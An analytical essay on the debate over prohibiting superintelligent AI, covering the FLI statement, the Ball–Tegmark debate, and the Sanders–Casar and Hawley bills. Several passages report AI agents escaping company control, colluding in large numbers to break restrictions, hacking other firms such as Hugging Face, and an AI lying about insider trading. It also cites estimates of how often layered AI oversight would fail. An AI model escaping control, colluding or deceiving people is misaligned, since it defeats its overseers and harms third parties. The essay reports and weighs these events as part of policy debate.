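None of these questions matches the statement exactly, because a prohibition on superintelligence would not affect most AI. The closest is one that Bryson Gillette asked 1,000 registered voters in late September 2026. *Superintelligent AI Could Impact How US Citizens Vote Next Week* (Mousicos, 2026) reports that 58% opposed companies building superintelligent AI, and 61% thought humans would keep little or no control over it. So FLI was right that superintelligence lacks public buy-in in the United States. It is much less clear that most Americans would choose a prohibition over strict regulation if offered both.

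### What a famous name adds

A writer who reviews graphics cards wrote the PC Gamer article, and its headline paired Fry with Bannon. The magazine would probably have ignored a letter signed only by computer scientists. But the celebrities also made the scientists less prominent in the coverage. Nolan's headline names Prince Harry, Branson and Bannon before the "AI godfathers", and O'Brien's mentions no AI scientists.

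Fry's signature also shows that the worry has reached people with no stake in the field, such as a research grant to win or a product to promote. The Center for AI Safety argues that critics used to dismiss the subject for its lack of scientific and public support, and that the breadth of the list proves opinions are changing. The list is fair evidence that concern is no longer confined to a few specialists. It is weaker evidence of how common the concern is, since FLI was looking for people who agreed with it and an open letter doesn't record those who declined to sign.

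Non-experts have every right to a say on the second condition. Whether people *want* superintelligence is not a technical question, so Fry's answer counts as much as Hinton's.

Fry's signature adds almost nothing to the case on whether anyone could control a superintelligence, because he got the argument from the people who make it. He narrated a video in which Hinton and Russell explain it, and he recommended the book by Yudkowsky and Soares. If they are wrong, he is wrong for the same reason, so treating his signature as further evidence counts their argument twice.

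## What did critics object to, and how did defenders answer?

The statement's most persistent critic was Dean Ball, a former AI adviser in the Trump White House who helped write its AI Action Plan. He called the statement counterproductive and silly, and argued about it online with several of its supporters. In late 2025 he debated it at length with Max Tegmark, FLI's president, in *Superintelligence: To Ban or Not to Ban?*, which Liron Shapira hosted for the podcast *Doom Debates*.

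### Would a legal definition ban the wrong things?

Ball said a ban would require a law that defined superintelligence. He imagined a system that has solved all the outstanding problems in mathematics, makes a century of scientific progress in five or ten years, speeds up AI research, and writes code and reasons about law better than anybody. He expected such a system by roughly 2030 and thought it would not necessarily be dangerous, but said many plausible definitions of superintelligence would include it. In practice, he said, the government would allow GPT-6 and forbid GPT-7 because somebody had decided GPT-7 was too scary.

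Defenders answered that people can agree on a goal before they write the rules. The blogger Scott Alexander said that a vague statement of intent lets people know that others care, and specific plans can come later. Daniel Kokotajlo, a former OpenAI researcher, signed the statement, calling it "basically common sense" while granting that much work remained. Tegmark said people were right to call for a ban on child labour before anyone had defined "child" or "labour". In the exchange thezvi records, Ball replied that child labour is far easier to restrict.

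He is right about that. A law that sets the working age a year too low does limited damage, and legislators could visit a mill and see the children working. Nobody has seen a superintelligence, and a badly drafted law could forbid a system that finds cures or allow one that nobody can control. This is a reason to draft carefully, but it doesn't show that people should wait until the drafting is finished to say what they want.

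Part of the system Ball imagined arrived early, in October 2026, when OpenAI released AI proofs of two well-known conjectures in theoretical computer science, the Unique Games Conjecture and L = BPL. Scott Aaronson describes this work in "The Mathocalypse" (October 2026). The proofs caused no loss of control, so Ball was right that extraordinary mathematical ability can be harmless in itself.

But his harmless system also accelerates AI research, the ability that worries many signatories most. The Office of Sen. Bernie Sanders says in *Sanders, Casar to Introduce Legislation to Ban Artificial Superintelligence* that OpenAI, Anthropic and Meta acknowledged in 2026 that their AI had escaped human control and hacked into other companies' systems.

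### Three attempts to write the rules

Senator Sanders and Representative Casar used those incidents to argue for their Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act. Under the bill's first test, a system counts as superintelligence if it matches or exceeds people, or if somebody could "easily" modify it to do so. A second test, in the summary they published on 3 September 2026, covers any system able to plan and carry out the disempowerment of humanity, for instance by overthrowing the US government.

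When the sponsors unveiled the bill three weeks later, Cappelletti's *Sen. Bernie Sanders unveils bill to ban artificial superintelligence* (2026) and Roll Call's *AI ‘superintelligence’ ban proposed by Casar, Sanders* (2026) both described the first test as exceeding human ability, without mentioning matching it. Either the sponsors had narrowed the wording or both reporters had shortened it.

The bill causes more trouble by also banning any system with a "superintelligence precursor characteristic", meaning a trait that "could lead to" superintelligence. According to Reason's *Bernie Sanders’ ‘superintelligence’ ban would criminalize today’s AI* (2026), there are six such traits, and nobody may develop, possess, fund or deploy a system that displays even one. They include deceiving humans, helping to design biological weapons, and being able to automate or greatly accelerate AI research.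 The sponsors themselves had said that today's models "can automate research to build smarter AI", so Reason concludes that the bill would outlaw systems that leading companies already have.

That conclusion seems right. The AI in the video Fry narrated, which lied about its insider trading, presumably already had the capacity to deceive humans in 2024. Casar says the bill would not pause all AI, but someone who recklessly broke it could face criminal penalties, with sentences of up to 20 years. This is very close to what Ball had predicted. The sponsors could fix some of the bill's faults by measuring how well a system does these things, so those faults don't prove that every definition must fail.

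Senator Josh Hawley had proposed a milder measure before the statement came out. His bill of 29 September 2025, summarised in LegisLetter's *S. 2938*, is aimed at much the same systems, including ones that might modify themselves to escape human control, but it would have the government evaluate them. A loose definition does less harm in such a bill, because a system included by mistake would only be tested. The Sanders–Casar bill would instead have the new agency supervise the destruction of any superintelligence it found.

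A limit on computation, like the one in the proposed international agreement, avoids the problem of definition because inspectors can count chips and arithmetic operations without deciding what intelligence is. But it would have the effect Ball feared, or a worse one, because the proposed limit is so low that it would stop GPT-6 as well as GPT-7. Scher and colleagues admit that their agreement would give up benefits from AI, surrender the American lead and create some openings for authoritarian abuse. They accept these drawbacks because they think even a 10% chance of extinction is intolerable.

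### Could anyone test for safety under a ban?

Ball disliked the condition "until proven safe". He surprised Kokotajlo by saying that he would have kept silent if the statement had simply said "we shouldn't do this ever". Kokotajlo had thought the statement's two conditions were a concession to people like Ball. Ball argued that somebody has to build a superintelligence, or at least big parts of it, and study it in a confined setting to find out whether it is safe. Under a ban, only an officially approved group could do that work, and that group would then have a monopoly on the most powerful technology in the world, perhaps as "a global governmental cartel".

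One defender, Simeon, replied that governments ban unsafe technologies without centralizing power, and that developers can prove safety before they build. Another defender, thezvi, doubts that anyone could ever prove a superintelligence safe, and would settle for reducing the risk to an acceptable level. Tegmark compared the problem to a drug trial, in which a few people take a new medicine before everyone else does.

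Ball's plan to build a superintelligence and study it in confinement depends on the confinement working. The comparison with a drug trial fails because a trial endangers only the volunteers who take the pills, while a superintelligence that escaped its test would endanger other people too. Weaker systems have already escaped theirs. According to the office of Sen. Bernie Sanders, more than 1,000 AI agents at OpenAI found their own way onto the internet, sent each other tens of thousands of messages and worked together to break the company's restrictions. OpenAI took nearly two weeks to notice.

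Researchers can learn something about controlling a superintelligence without building one. Tegmark and three of his students at MIT calculated how well people might control one through a chain of AI overseers, each supervising a somewhat stronger system. In their most optimistic scenario, control failed 92% of the time. But a calculation like this is much more useful for raising doubts than for establishing a consensus that a real system will be safe. Somebody would eventually have to switch one on, which the statement forbids, and its defenders have not explained how to get around this problem.

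A monopoly is less certain, since many laboratories around the world are allowed to handle lethal viruses. But governments would probably let far fewer groups work on superintelligence, so Ball's worry remains.

### A ban or a licence?

When Shapira asked Tegmark about the problem of defining superintelligence, Tegmark said the law need not define it. He wanted an agency for AI like the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA), which decides whether a new medicine may go on sale. Requirements would be light for translation software and much heavier for AI that designs DNA. A company with a very powerful system would have to show that it could keep the system under control. Tegmark based this on the regulation of nuclear power, where he said a company can start building a reactor only after calculating that a meltdown is likely less than once in 10,000 years.

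Ball pointed out that this was a licensing regime, and Tegmark agreed. Under such a regime, a company that satisfied the regulator could go ahead even if most of the public objected, whereas the statement also requires public buy-in. Tegmark talked mostly about selling and launching AI, but the statement prohibits developing it. In his closing remarks, Ball noted that Tegmark had not spent much time defending the statement itself. That criticism was fair, and it applies equally to Stuart Russell's claim that the statement is "not a ban".

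The difference between a licence requirement and a ban may not matter for some time. Tegmark thinks no company could make a safety case for superintelligence today, and he would be content to wait 20 years for one. Until a company can get a licence, the requirement has the same effect as a ban. The two would have different effects if a company produced a convincing safety case and most people still opposed building superintelligence.

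Ball disliked the licence too. He said the aviation regulator asks a manufacturer about the chemistry of the turbine blades and who is responsible for risk inside the company, but never asks it to prove that a plane won't crash. Nobody, he said, has an equivalent list of questions for an AI that can do almost anything. He also expected the regulator's job to grow. A law that made the Supreme Court vote on whether GPT-7 would take over the world wouldn't particularly worry him, because he thought all nine justices would say no. But he thought a panel that included union representatives might block the same model to protect jobs if it were asked whether GPT-7 would be good for the economy. Tegmark accepted that this could get very political and offered to start with a single rule, that a company must make a good case that its system won't overthrow the US government.

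Tegmark's favourite example was thalidomide, a morning sickness drug that caused severe birth defects. He said it had harmed more than 100,000 American babies. In fact, the FDA had refused to approve it, and very few of the roughly 10,000 children it harmed were American, a history that supports his case better than his own version does.

Ball would rather let people sue when AI harms them and base standards on experience. He admitted that this fails for the worst cases. If a model helped somebody start a pandemic that did $100 trillion of damage, the victims could bankrupt OpenAI and still recover almost nothing. He expected standards to emerge gradually over a decade or more. When Tegmark asked whether that might be after superintelligence, Ball said "maybe, yes".

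Tegmark has the stronger argument here. People learned from accidents with fire and cars, but no government puts hydrogen bombs on sale to learn from the accidents that follow. Ball explains convincingly how a licensing agency can go wrong, but he doesn't say what would protect people from a first accident too big to recover from.

### Over 90%, or one in 10,000

Shapira attributed the whole dispute between Ball and Tegmark to their different estimates of the chance of a catastrophe. Ball put it at about 0.01% and Tegmark at over 90%. Shapira later misquoted Ball's figure as 0.1%, but Nathan Labenz also gives it as 0.01% in his introduction to the debate.

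Neither number deserves much weight. Ball later wrote that he made his up on the spot because he considers the concept unserious. Tegmark was estimating the chance that people lose control if AI stays unregulated. He doesn't expect that to happen, and described himself as quite optimistic.

In 2024 Ball opposed a Californian bill on catastrophic risks from AI because he could not see how the models of the time would help anyone make a bioweapon. Then OpenAI released o1, a model that reasoned through problems step by step. Ball could now see how the model's abilities might help someone make a virus in a laboratory, and he supported a narrower bill the following year. He has seen no such path to human extinction. Tegmark thinks Ball asks for too much in wanting to see one, since the makers of thalidomide could not have explained in advance how it would damage a baby's limbs. He wants the companies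 to carry the burden of proof.

Shapira is probably right that the two would agree on much more if each put the risk at 25%. They would still have to write a definition and decide who may run the tests.

### Would China build it anyway?

Mindplex's *The misguided crusade against superintelligence* (2025) predicts that a Western ban would push research into less regulated countries and give China a monopoly. It adds that North Korea or criminal gangs might also build a superintelligence, so if governments outlaw it, "only outlaws will develop it". Ball also saw a big disadvantage in the United States slowing down while others carried on. But he didn't regard defeat by China as the worst outcome, and said he wasn't sure what losing the race would mean. He was more afraid of a society in which a few people control AI, a protected middle class lives off its legal privileges and everybody else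 is stuck below them. He thought licensing made that more likely.

Tegmark answered that there are two races. One is for economic, technological and military dominance, which a country wins by building powerful tools that it can control. The other is the "suicide race" to be first to release a superintelligence that nobody can control. He was confident that the Chinese Communist Party would never let a company build something that could overthrow it. As evidence he repeated a story from Elon Musk, who told Chinese officials in 2023 that a superintelligence would run China and saw that many of them looked unhappy. Within a month or so, Tegmark said, China issued its first AI regulations. The timing proves little, because China had already regulated recommendation algorithms in 2022.

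The distinction is sound, but it will only persuade governments that believe superintelligence is uncontrollable. A leader who accepted Ball's estimate would see a race worth winning, and President Trump appears to see it that way. "Whoever wins superintelligence wins," he said in September 2026, according to Roll Call, and he again rejected what he called a "globalist scheme to control" AI. The two races also largely overlap, because a country that keeps building better tools gets closer to superintelligence whether it means to or not.

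Supporters of a ban disagree about who should move first. Des Browne, a former British defence secretary who signed the statement, argues in *The Case for Banning Superintelligent AI, Before It's Too Late*, published by the defence think tank RUSI, that Britain should prohibit superintelligence at home and then gather a coalition. His reason is that no state gains from a technology that would strip all states of their sovereignty. Scher and colleagues estimate that if the United States stopped alone, the nearest Chinese company would catch up in about six months. A pact between the two countries that nobody enforced elsewhere might gain a couple of years. On those figures, a national ban is useful mainly as a step towards an international one. Brendan Steinhauser, who runs the Alliance for Secure AI, praised Sanders and Casar for taking the subject seriously but would not endorse their ban.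 He had called for an "enforceable, verifiable" deal between Trump and Xi Jinping.

Tristan Harris, a signatory, cites as a precedent the agreement between Xi and President Biden that neither country would use AI in the command of its nuclear weapons. He says Xi personally asked to add it to their last meeting. It shows that the two governments can agree about AI, but they gave up little by making that promise. A ban on superintelligence would require each to let the other check how its data centers were being used.

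### Is it futile?

Mindplex also calls the signatories deluded, because FLI's 2023 pause letter had more than 30,000 signatures and no company paused. The essay predicts that the new petition will fail too, because investors want profits and armies want an advantage. It also opposes a ban out of a belief that humanity has a cosmic duty to give birth to superintelligent "mind children", but its point about the pause letter doesn't depend on that belief.

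A failed appeal can also do harm. thezvi at first welcomed the pause letter but now thinks that was a mistake, because opponents have used the letter for years to mock anyone who worries about advanced AI.

The pause letter mainly asked companies to stop, while the statement calls for a prohibition. Tegmark answers that other industries also had lobbyists and still ended up with safety standards. By the autumn of 2026, legislators in London and Washington had introduced bills to ban superintelligence. Employees at OpenAI and Google DeepMind had endorsed the American bill, though Cappelletti thinks it is unlikely to pass a Republican Congress.

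It is unclear how much the statement contributed. Sanders knew of it, since he had quoted it in his draft of the U.S. Senate's *Artificial Intelligence Data Center Moratorium Act* (2026). But when he and Casar announced their superintelligence bill, they cited the summer's AI escapes and the companies' unkept promises to stop, and did not mention the statement. The escapes may well have had more influence than any petition could.

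### Is superintelligence a distraction?

Sriram Krishnan, a White House AI adviser at the time, called the statement a "Stop AI" letter. He had also said that he didn't expect even human-level AI soon. thezvi saw a tension between these views, because if superintelligence is a long way off, a reasonable ban on it would hardly affect anybody's work for years. This is a good reply as long as the ban is limited to superintelligence, but the ban in the Sanders–Casar bill isn't.

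In *Superintelligence is a Fairy Tale. But Chasing It Can Still Cause Harm*, the computer scientist Cal Newport goes further than Krishnan. He says nobody knows how to build a superintelligence, or whether one is possible, and that making language models bigger won't be nearly enough. AI companies answer that their models will work out the rest by designing better versions of themselves. Newport dismisses this as a story Silicon Valley has been telling since the 1960s.

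Ball and Tegmark had argued about the same scenario. Ball said that every general-purpose technology improves itself in this way, since people use iron tools to make better iron and computers to design better computers, and that none has led to runaway improvement. Tegmark replied that a human had always been in the loop to set the pace, whereas no human does so in a nuclear explosion, where one splitting atom leads to two, then four, then eight.

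In November 2026, according to Reason, the evaluator METR estimated that Anthropic's models were improving on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as in an earlier period, and attributed most of the acceleration to the use of AI in research. That is far short of an intelligence explosion, and people still run the research. But it is some evidence that AI can speed up its own development, and Newport is too quick to call the idea a rhetorical crutch.

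Newport still wants the government to intervene so that companies go back to making useful products, which is close to FLI's wish for controllable AI tools. In the summer of 2026, agents that OpenAI was testing attacked Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. Newport thinks OpenAI was reckless because it was so eager to pass a hacking test on the way to superintelligence, and compares this to sending a fleet of experimental self-driving cars onto the motorway in the hope that one gets through. But if he is right about the technology, a ban on superintelligence would forbid something the companies can't do, and the experiment that led to the attack would still be legal.
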